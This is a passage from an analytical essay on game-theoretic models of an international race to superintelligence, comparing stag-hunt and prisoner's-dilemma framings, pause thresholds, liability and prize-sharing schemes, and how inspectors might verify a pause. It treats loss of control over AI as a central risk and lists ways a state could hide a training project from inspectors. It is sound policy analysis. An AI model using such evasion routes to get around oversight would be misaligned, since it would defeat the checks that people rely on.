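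Rendall and colleagues describe a similar argument about states. In 2024 Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because it could use some of its lead for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the US government would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. The saviour premium depends only on what a state believes, so a state's belief in its own caution would speed up the race just as much even if it were unjustified.

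### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that a superpower that attacked the other during the Cold War could expect a second strike to destroy it.

Tan expresses this in the same terms as his AGI model, where q is now the chance that a first strike fails to destroy the enemy's arsenal and brings retaliation. A state that waits gets about 0, so striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (I+qD)/(1−q). This threshold rises with D. With I = 1 and q = 50%, it is 12 when D is 10 and 102 when D is 100. Raising q to 90% with D at 100 increases it to 910.

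This is the same formula as the break-even value in the AGI race, because in both cases the state compares acting with getting 0. But Tan assumes that the nuclear rival holds back if the first state does, while the AGI rival deploys if the first state doesn't. A state that knew enemy missiles were about to launch could not expect to get 0 by waiting, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows that it may then do better to strike first. Similarly, a state whose rival will not deploy AGI can get 0 by not deploying either.

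### If nobody deploys

Tan's result comes from comparing the leader with the follower, and there is a follower only if somebody deploys. The comparison therefore leaves out the outcome a pause is meant to bring about, in which neither state deploys and both get 0. This is surprising because Tan started from the theory of firms that all hold back.

The table's example, with a prize of 5 and D = 10, is a stag hunt. A state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy too, since −3.5 is better than −5, but one that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, since 0 is better than −3.5.

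The same is true throughout the suicide region. The prize there is above the pre-emption value, so a state does best to deploy if its rival is about to deploy, but below the break-even value, so it does best to wait if its rival will wait. The suicide region is therefore exactly the range of prizes for which the game is a stag hunt. Just above that range, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would break a pause to win the prize. If the prize is larger still, the game is a deadlock, because both states would rather race than pause. With D = 10 and an even chance of going first, that happens once the prize is worth more than 22.

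The cost of disaster, D, can deter a state from deploying if it expects its rival to wait, but not if it is sure its rival will deploy. If the prize is worth 20 and D is 10, a state that deploys while its rival waits expects to gain 4, so a pause would need penalties to hold. If D is 100, the state expects to lose 41, so it has no reason to break the pause.

The usefulness of Tan's model therefore depends on whether somebody will deploy regardless, which becomes more likely with more competitors. Tan notes that D still cancels when there are several players. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of deploying regardless, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. However, most of the 72 programmes are probably far from success, and governments can stop projects on their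 own territory.

Rendall and colleagues, however, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim has been promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This suggests that it is not determined to win whatever the consequences.

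But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. This is how a stag hunt can go wrong. If American leaders mistakenly expect China to deploy, then by Tan's comparison they should deploy first and accept −3.5, even though both countries could have had 0. If Chinese leaders see this coming, they have the same reason to hurry, and the mistaken belief becomes true.

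### If safety improves while both wait

The stag hunt reply to Tan's model covers only a single moment, but a pause has to last. Tan's own formula for safety research implies that a pause becomes harder to sustain as it makes AGI safer, because safer AGI is more tempting to deploy.

With V = 5, D = 10 and I = 1, deploying while the rival waits becomes the better choice once q falls below about 27%. If each state expects the other to deploy at that point, it would rather deploy slightly earlier, when the danger is almost the same and it can still be first. The other state can foresee this too, and would rather deploy even earlier.

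By this reasoning, each state keeps moving its deployment earlier until leading is no better than following. That happens when the chance of safety equals I/V, which is only 20% here. Both the leader and the follower then have an expected payoff of −8, so each state has given up the chance of a much safer deployment for fear of coming second.

Tan does not take this reasoning to its conclusion, but he describes a similar problem, which he calls "breakout" instability. If two states could monitor each other perfectly, the leading state could relax and work on safety while its rival was clearly years away from AGI. But monitoring could also show a lagging state that its rival was about to deploy, and the lagging state might then rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

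The unravelling depends on three strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, each state believes the other will eventually break the pause, and deployment is a single, irreversible act. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can stop and restart, the cost of disaster doesn't cancel out, because a leader that slows down reduces the danger to itself.

The shared danger can also protect a firm that pauses, because its rival still has reason to avoid a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh use this to set a lower bound on the pausing firm's expected payoff. Slowing down need not reduce profits much, either. In one of their examples, where the risk is intermediate, a small leader slows until its rival catches up, although the rival never slows. The leader's expected profits are only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout.

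Secrecy justifies some of Tan's pessimism. If each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. At high risk, pacing can survive any delay, but racing by both firms is also an equilibrium whenever there is a delay, however short.

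### Voluntary pauses and warning shots

Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. This is right when the prize is above the break-even value, since each state would then gain by cheating. Inside the suicide region, an agreement only has to change what each state expects the other to do, not the payoffs, though that may still be very difficult. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs outweigh the first-mover advantage, even though the model also assumes that somebody will build AGI.

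Tan is equally doubtful about warning shots, serious but survivable accidents that some people expect to do for AI what Chernobyl did for nuclear power. His examples include a trading system that sets off a global financial crash, and software that balances the electricity grid by cutting off power to hospitals. Tan argues that such an accident would raise the states' estimates of D, but that the pre-emption value doesn't depend on D. If one state thought itself safer than the other, a higher D would even make it deploy sooner.

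But an accident would also give the states evidence about q, which does affect the pre-emption value. Suppose a grid failure raised both states' estimates of q from 50% to 90%. The pre-emption value would rise from 2 to 10, and neither state would deploy first for a prize of 5. A warning shot could therefore stop the race even in Tan's model, if it was alarming enough and both states took it as evidence about their own systems. If each blamed the accident on the other's carelessness, the saviour premium would grow instead.

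A higher D also makes both states less willing to break an existing pause, because it raises the break-even value. Tan's comparison leaves out this benefit.

### Making the leader pay

Tan thinks the payoffs themselves have to change, and he proposes two ways to change them. The first is to make the leader liable for an extra cost that the follower doesn't share. In his revised paper, the target is the smallest prize for which a planner who cared equally about both states would allow deployment. The planner counts the disaster twice, once for each state, so this prize is (I+2qD)/(1−q). With I = 1, q = 50% and D = 10, that is 22, compared with the leader's own break-even value of 12. Even this target is low, because it ignores every country outside the race.

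If the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D raises the pre-emption value to the planner's threshold. In the example, the leader would owe 20 if its AGI proved unsafe. The revision replaced a formula in Tan's December 2025 draft which implied that no liability was needed in a winner-takes-all race. That implication cannot be right, because the pressure to deploy is greatest in such a race.

The obvious weakness is that nobody would be left to pay or collect after an extinction. Tan therefore wants the leader to hand over the money before it deploys, either by issuing a catastrophe bond or by placing the money in escrow with an independent custodian. The leader would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

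This is a sensible repair, and it would require a smaller deposit than his formula suggests. Under the formula, the leader pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, but it would lose the deposit after any uncertified deployment, so a deposit of 2qD, or 10 in the example, would have the same effect as a liability of 20.

The deposit would still be far too large for a real extinction risk. Tan admits that no company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and he regards liability as most useful for disasters that people survive. A smaller deposit would raise the pre-emption value by less but would still narrow the suicide region.

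Liability is also easier to impose on companies than on states. A company answers to courts, but a custodian holding a superpower's deposit would have to withhold it from a government that had just gained the means to dominate the world. Tan concedes that a state might consider that power worth losing its deposit.

### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize, S. The pre-emption value then becomes:

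I/((1−2S)(1−q))

With equal shares, no state would deploy merely to be first, because the leader and the follower would receive the same benefits and only the leader would bear the burden of deploying. Smaller shares weaken the incentive to be first much less. In the example, promising the follower a quarter of the prize raises the pre-emption value only from 2 to 4. Raising it to the planner's threshold of 22 would require a share of about 45%. If D were 100, the share would have to be more than 49%, so a worse disaster requires a more nearly equal split.

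Tan suggests a treaty modelled on the "windfall clause", a proposal to distribute the profits of advanced AI widely. Sharing the profits would address the final sprint more directly than liability does, because it reduces the fear of coming second. It would also prevent the unravelling, which depends on each state gaining by going just before the other.

But the winner would have to hand over the promised share just when it is best able to refuse. Tan's model assumes that the first state to deploy safe AGI dominates the other completely, so it could keep the whole prize despite any agreement. A rival that expects this will treat its promised share as worth close to nothing, and will have almost as strong a reason to deploy first as it would without an agreement.

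## The case for pausing together

A joint pause does not depend on the winner's promises, because nobody has won yet. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can work, but in several other models a purely self-interested nation would pause if its rival did too. These models differ on why it would pause and how bad a disaster would have to be for it to do so.

### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned, so a level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster.

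In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1−e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

By cutting its safety a little, a team improves its chance of winning but makes its own victory more likely to end badly. If no team knows how able anyone is, itself included, these effects balance when each of the n teams chooses this safety level:

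s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. If μ and enmity, e, are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. Five teams would each choose 0.2, raising the chance of disaster to 80%. But if the enmity between two teams fell to 0.5, both would choose complete safety without a treaty, because the extra speed would no longer be worth the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

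More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn either their own abilities or everyone's. When abilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes restraint harder, but the firms in their model can respond when a rival speeds up, whereas these teams choose only once.

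### Accepting the racers' assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating on its advocates' own assumptions. Katzke and Futerman wrote it just after a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. They argue that such a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this and put their own survival first.

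On those assumptions, the race could start a war, because a rival might attack the data centres before its own nuclear deterrent became useless. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not notice what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but the size of the data centres makes that unlikely. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

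Rendall and colleagues add that miscalculation could cause war. Governments can't easily measure AI capability the way they count aircraft and missiles, so each side might believe it would win.

Even a government confident in its alignment work has a reason to hold back, which is the danger of war. In the two-nation model at q = 5%, a nation that races alone expects to gain 0.50. If racing also carried slightly more than a 5% chance of a war as bad as losing control, that gain would disappear.

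Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its owner. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think the sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would make control harder. This is a good reply to someone who expects AI to be decisive but treats it as an ordinary weapon. However, they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and their argument does not show that q is high. Someone who thought alignment was easy could accept most of it.

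Katzke and Futerman illustrate the stag hunt they see in the race by giving each state 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The numbers fit this description only if each pair in their table lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They are right that a better joint outcome lowers the confidence required, but the one-in-nine figure depends on invented payoffs.

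They also describe a case in which a rational state would race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10% risk of ruin. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers equally ruinous whether or not China keeps control. A government that puts survival first would build. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, so even an imperfect agreement could be enough.

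### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one at a time. The table shows what one nation gets from each outcome.

| Outcome for one nation | Racing advocates' view | Counting the dangers | Doubting that the winner would dominate | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
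| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a stag hunt. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a 5 is better than a 3, but we can't use the difference between them to calculate how likely disaster has to be or how far a nation must trust its rival.

They argue for counting the dangers partly because a race makes safety research less useful. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer can handle more capable AI than it has built. Tests can show that a system is about to exceed what the developer can handle, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A race also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI can help with safety work for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it. These are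 better reasons to accept Tegmark's fourth premise, that racing makes both sides cut safety, than his unsupported assertion that both will cut corners.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, counting the dangers lowers only the payoff when both nations race, so it does not change the type of game. But a nation that raced alone would face many of the same dangers, so its payoff should fall too. In the two-nation model, that lower payoff is enough to make the game a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead arrive at a stag hunt by doubting that the winner would dominate and by adding the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. Their conclusion could therefore hold even if loss of control is unlikely.

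### RAND's condition for stable caution

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues replaces the rankings with quantities. First place is worth A and second place B, a cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability x, and both countries pay an expected cost c if either accelerates. Caution on both sides is an equilibrium when:

(0.5−x)(A−B) < c

The left side, the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival, is 2 with the earlier values (A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25).

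Abraham and colleagues then extend the race over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and meanwhile the countries earn returns from the AI they already have. If each country keeps to one policy throughout, joint caution is an equilibrium when:

((1−p)/p) × ((0.5−x)(A−B) − c) < r

Here r is how much more a country earns per round from joint caution than from accelerating alone. If r is positive, joint caution can survive even where the one-off game would be a prisoner's dilemma. But r may well be negative, since a country that accelerates gets better products sooner. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and accelerating alone earns an extra 0.2 per round. For joint caution to survive, the cost c must then exceed 3.8, compared with 2 before. Commercial profits could therefore keep countries racing even when the final prize alone would not justify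 it.

Countries that can respond to each other have a better chance of staying cautious. In one strategy that the RAND researchers consider, both develop cautiously until either accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is probably many rounds away, this works as long as both countries do better per round under joint caution than under joint acceleration. The threat of permanent acceleration is weaker when AGI is close, because there may be few rounds left to carry it out.

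If a country's rival is sure to accelerate, c gives the country no reason to hold back, however large c is, because both countries suffer it in full even if the cautious one finishes first.

### Two thresholds for pausing

Roussel and colleagues instead make the danger depend on which state wins. It is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner "paused" by developing AI with maximum safety.

The rest of their model has four variables:

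- The capability gap, Δ, measures the leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything. It is a fraction, unlike the W in the two-nation model.
- The cost of disaster, D, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. A safe loss is worth 1−W.
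- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how unsure everyone is about what superintelligence requires. If σ is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. If it is large, the result is closer to a coin toss.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with this probability:

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the two states are otherwise equal and σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 82%.

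Suppose the winner takes everything. If a state's rival pauses, racing raises the state's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5%, but it also raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12.3%. Dividing the 19.5-point gain by 12.3 gives the first threshold, about 1.6. If disaster is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the state should pause too.

If its rival races, a state that pauses gives up much more and reduces the risk of disaster much less. Its chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18.2%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12.3%. Pausing is then worthwhile only if disaster is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

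The table repeats the calculation with twice as much uncertainty.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **If the rival pauses** | | |
| Chance of a safe win gained by racing (percentage points) | 19.5 | 7.7 |
| Chance of disaster added by racing (percentage points) | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| Pause if disaster costs at least | 1.6 safe wins | 0.8 safe wins |
| **If the rival races** | | |
| Chance of a safe win lost by pausing (percentage points) | 24.3 | 10.4 |
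| Chance of disaster removed by pausing (percentage points) | 2.74 | 4.81 |
| Pause if disaster costs at least | 8.9 safe wins | 2.2 safe wins |

Greater uncertainty favours pausing because it makes speed less decisive. When the uncertainty, σ, rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a pausing state's chance of beating a racing one rises from 18% to 32%. A smaller prize also favours pausing. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

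Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows disaster to be worse than defeat, although Roussel and colleagues say that this distinguishes their own model from it. In the older model, a team with any enmity below 1 would rather see its rival succeed than suffer a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, enmity is W/(1+D), and both of their thresholds depend on W and D only through that ratio. Their results differ because each state must either pause or accept the full 15% risk, whereas a team in the older model can always cut its safety slightly.

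### The four worlds

For equal states, the two thresholds separate three of the paper's four "worlds": Preemption, where both states race; Trust, where each should match the other; and Safe Harmony, where both pause.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 that racing adds. It would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and 62% of the time if it paused and the laggard raced. The leader should pause, whatever the laggard does, once disaster is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard is unlikely to win unless it races, so it will race against a pausing leader until disaster is about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

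When one state leads and disaster is more than 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states pause. Neither needs to trust the other, because the leader would pause anyway and the laggard's best reply is to do the same. Between equal states, this happens only once disaster is 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, so an agreement matters most when the rivals are close. If the United States is as far ahead as some critics of the race believe, a joint pause should be easier to reach than between equals, provided that Chinese leaders also consider disaster bad enough.

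### Why the gap matters

The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 is the model's most important result for the suicide-race argument. It separates the claim that a nation should pause if its rival does from the claim that it should pause whatever its rival does, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose two equal states each consider disaster five times as bad as a safe win is good, with σ = 0.1. Each expects 0.50 from a joint pause and only 0.08 from breaking it, so each has a good reason to keep it. But if a state expects its rival to race, it should race too, because racing then yields −0.33 and pausing yields −0.43. Both may therefore end up racing, even though each would be better off losing safely to a careful rival, which is worth 0.

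The running example put victory at 1, defeat at −1 and disaster at −9. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, where defeat is worth 0, the same disaster is as bad as four safe wins are good. At σ = 0.1, the example also falls inside this gap, because the disaster is bad enough to justify a joint pause but not pausing while a rival races. At σ = 0.2, it is bad enough to justify both.

In this model, a more dangerous race strengthens the case for a joint pause but can weaken the case for pausing against a racer. If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, with σ = 0.1, the threshold is 2.9 for a joint pause and 5.2 for pausing against a racer. If the risk is 30%, the thresholds are 0.6 and about 21. The threshold for pausing against a racer rises because a state that accepts more risk also gains more speed. A racer running a 30% risk beats a pausing rival 95% of the time, so the pausing state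 has little chance of preventing the disaster by winning.

If the extra risk brought no extra speed, the thresholds at 30% would be only 0.3 and 3.1. It therefore matters whether the danger comes from cutting corners or from the technology itself. Tegmark mostly argues that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, which would make it dangerous even without a race. But if he is right, even a careful winner would face some risk. If a pausing state that won still had a 5% chance of disaster, a racing one had a 15% chance, and speed depended on the difference between those risks, the thresholds would be 2.0 and 6.3. The gap would be smaller but still large.

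### Limits of the models

The 15% figure in Roussel and colleagues' model is a judgement based on surveys. They cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for extinction was about 5%, and an earlier one that put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Given that range, 15% is reasonable, but survey respondents were estimating AI's overall danger, whereas the model's figure should be the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. Changing the figure moves the model's thresholds a good deal, though there is a gap between them at 5%, 15% and 30%.

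Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. These ties are mainly a reason to look carefully at the assumptions, since anyone can check the algebra. Another of the seven, Leonard Dung, helped draw up the payoff tables, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

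The states in Roussel and colleagues' model also choose only once. In a longer contest, the researchers expect pausing to remain rational until further safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival, which suggests that progress on safety during a pause could end it. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more encouraging, because the threat of a future race can help sustain restraint today. Root found that repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each made competition between the United States and China worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he added cumulative dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, so repetition may not produce cooperation by itself.

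The models of joint pausing by Roussel and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues have only two players. More competitors would probably make a pause harder, as the rise from 50% to 80% in Armstrong and colleagues' example suggests. The race in Roussel and colleagues' model also ends with the first superintelligence, so the model leaves out any danger from the loser's AI.

Treating each state as a single decision-maker may be the most serious simplification. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also plays a domestic game with an election every four years. A ruling party might gain votes from an AI boom and leave the danger to its successors, even if a joint pause were better for the country. Companies have their own reasons to continue. The decision therefore depends on the leader's effective D, which could be much lower than the nation's.

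Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of D are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. In November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

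This evidence is weaker than it looks. Signing a declaration is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up superintelligence. Much of the public concern is about how likely disaster is, which the model fixes at 15%, rather than how bad it would be. Policy since then has been mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. That is hard to reconcile with believing that disaster would be many times worse than victory would be good, unless the administration also thinks that disaster is very unlikely or that China will race anyway.

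## Whether rivals would trust and keep an agreement

A government willing to keep a joint pause still has to judge whether its rival will keep it. In a stag hunt, pausing is the better choice only if the rival is likely enough to pause too. The two-nation model gives the minimum probability required.

### How much trust a pause needs

In the worked example, victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9. If q is 30%, racing leaves a nation 2.0 worse off than pausing when its rival pauses, but 0.7 better off when its rival races.

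Let p be the probability that the rival pauses, and assume that the rival decides independently, so nothing this nation does can change p. Pausing is better when:

p × 2.0 > (1−p) × 0.7

This requires p to be above 0.7/2.7, or about 26%. When W and L are equal, the general formula for the trust a nation needs is:

p* = (1−q)W/(qD)

| | q = 15% | q = 30% | q = 60% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
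| Loss from racing if the rival pauses | 0.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Gain from racing if the rival races | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Trust needed before pausing | 63% | 26% | 7% | 1% |

At q = 10%, the formula gives 100%. When q is lower, a nation would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

If governments give misalignment a high probability (q), this helps a treaty mainly by reducing their motive to cheat and their need for trust. When q is above 10%, neither side has a motive to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. As q rises further, each side also needs less trust in the other. Two governments that put q at 15% have to be fairly sure of each other, while two that put it at 60% could both pause even if each thought the other would probably cheat.

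Fear of defeat, by contrast, raises the trust a stag hunt requires, though L has no effect on whether the game is a stag hunt. If defeat were as bad as disaster (L = 9), a nation that put q at 30% would need to be 64% confident that its rival would pause, instead of 26%. At q = 60%, it would need to be 29% confident instead of 7%. So a government that dreads Chinese or American rule can strongly want a joint pause and still find it hard to join one.

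### When only one side believes it

These figures apply when both governments have the same credence. Suppose instead that American leaders put q at 5% and Chinese leaders put it at 60%. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma for the Americans, so they race no matter what China does.

The Chinese would hold back if they saw even a 7% chance of an American pause. But if they know what the Americans think, they will put the chance near zero and race as well. They will do so even though they think the race is more likely than not to end in disaster, because their expected payoff is −5.4 if they race and −5.8 if they hold back.

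The Americans would also have preferred a joint pause, but a doubting government has no reason to keep one that nobody enforces. In this example, it would keep the pause if breaking it carried a penalty worth more than half the value of victory, or if evidence raised its estimate of q above 10%.

Agreement is also harder because governments can't see each other's estimates. A government that puts q at 15% will race if it sees more than a 37% chance that its rival will. If two such governments each see a 40% chance that the other is a doubter, both will race, even though neither is a doubter. If both put q at 60%, the same suspicion would not make them race.

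### Aschenbrenner's objection

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if both governments took AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they would also realise that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that a few months' delay might leave a country behind for good. He thought an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race because "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence by one party, would be too easy and too tempting. He added that climate treaties had not gone well, even though he considered climate change a far easier problem.

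A state that accepts Tegmark's premise, however, has nothing to gain by breaking out of an agreement, because a lead of a few months is worth a great deal only to a government that expects to control what it builds. Aschenbrenner was describing governments that had grasped the value of superintelligence, and he assumed that this value would matter more to them than the danger. In the worked example, the danger outweighs the value if they put q above 10%.

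His stronger point is that each side would fear the other acting on the incentive. At q = 15%, that fear is enough to start a race unless each side is at least 63% confident that the other will keep the agreement. Two governments with a long history of mistrust may never reach that level of confidence, particularly if a breakout takes months and nobody can detect it in advance.

The reply to Aschenbrenner also depends on who decides, because people within one state can hold different estimates of q. A president might put it at 5% while his advisers put it at 40%. A laboratory might also start a secret project before any minister hears of it.

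A change of government could also end a pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that power in the rival country passes to someone who would break the pause, and that outsiders could not tell. After five years, the chance that the rival was still pausing would be 59%, which is too low for a government that puts q at 15% to keep trusting its rival. A government that puts q at 30% could keep trusting its rival for twelve years, and one that puts it at 60% could do so for twenty-four. In the United States, this risk arises at scheduled elections. A change of leader in China would be rarer, but probably harder for foreigners to interpret.

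The most awkward possibility is that one side solves alignment in secret. A government that believes the suicide-race argument keeps the pause because it fears its own AI. If its researchers cut q from 30% to 5% and tell no other country, a dash becomes worth 0.50 to that government. The rival can't know whether this has happened, and a secret solution becomes more likely every year if both sides spend the pause working hard on alignment.

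A government that wrongly thinks it has solved alignment will break the agreement just as readily as one that has solved it, and nobody can fully test a method for controlling superintelligence without building a superintelligence. If many teams judge their own methods, the one that decides to go ahead is likely to be the one that most overestimates its method.

The best remedy is probably to share alignment research, or to do it together, so that neither side can get far ahead. Both governments would then know when q was falling towards the point where cheating becomes worthwhile, and could renegotiate. Each could also expect safe AI of its own later, which reduces the gain from breaking out now. But some alignment research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it could shorten the time a breakout takes.

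### What inspectors could see

Inspections can give governments some of the trust they lack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is keeping the pause. Suppose also that inspectors would find a secret project 60% of the time if one existed, and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government's confidence should rise to about 71%. At q = 15%, that is high enough for the government to keep pausing, whereas 50% was not.

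Inspection can also restrain a doubter, because the rival can respond to cheating by racing too. A government that puts q at 5% gains 0.50 by racing alone, but gets −0.45 if inspectors catch it early enough for the rival to start its own project on equal terms. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of such detection is below about 53%. At q = 1%, inspectors would need to catch cheating about 91% of the time to deter it.

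In both cases, detection has to come early. Annual inspections would be little use against a breakout that takes three months.

Inspectors could start by tracking chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, so governments could in principle keep a register of where the chips go. The United States already controls some of this trade. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. In November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

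That second measure shows how a register of sales could fail, since a country can use chips it doesn't own. China is also building its own supply of chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop that supply, and that they were probably many years behind. A register that relied on Western suppliers would cover less of China's computing power as Chinese production grew.

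Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand advanced chips, with their servers and cooling, draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, substations and cooling equipment, but the photographs do not show what the chips are computing. Inspectors would need access to the site, or to records of its power use and network traffic, to find that out. A traditional large training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy for weeks, which differs from the pattern of answering customers' questions. Both governments would be reluctant to let foreigners look, because the same buildings may hold commercial secrets or run military software.

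Several routes to superintelligence would be harder to spot:

- A developer could split a training run among many smaller sites.
- It could improve an existing model through trial and error, which consists largely of running the model and can look much like ordinary use.
- It could develop better algorithms with few chips and save the large run for the end.
- It could steal a finished model, which is only a set of files.

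Theft already causes friction. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo blaming Chinese organisations for "industrial-scale" theft of American companies' most advanced AI.

Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If they became three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect. It would also have to deal with the data centres that already run ordinary AI products, because a government could use them for a secret project without building anything.

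Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a project on the scale of today's largest, at least in the first years of a pause, but a poor chance of catching a small and efficient one. Governments that put q at 60% could accept those odds, but governments that put it at 15% might not.

### What China's leaders appear to believe

Chinese leaders have begun to mention loss of control, the danger at the centre of Tegmark's argument. In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

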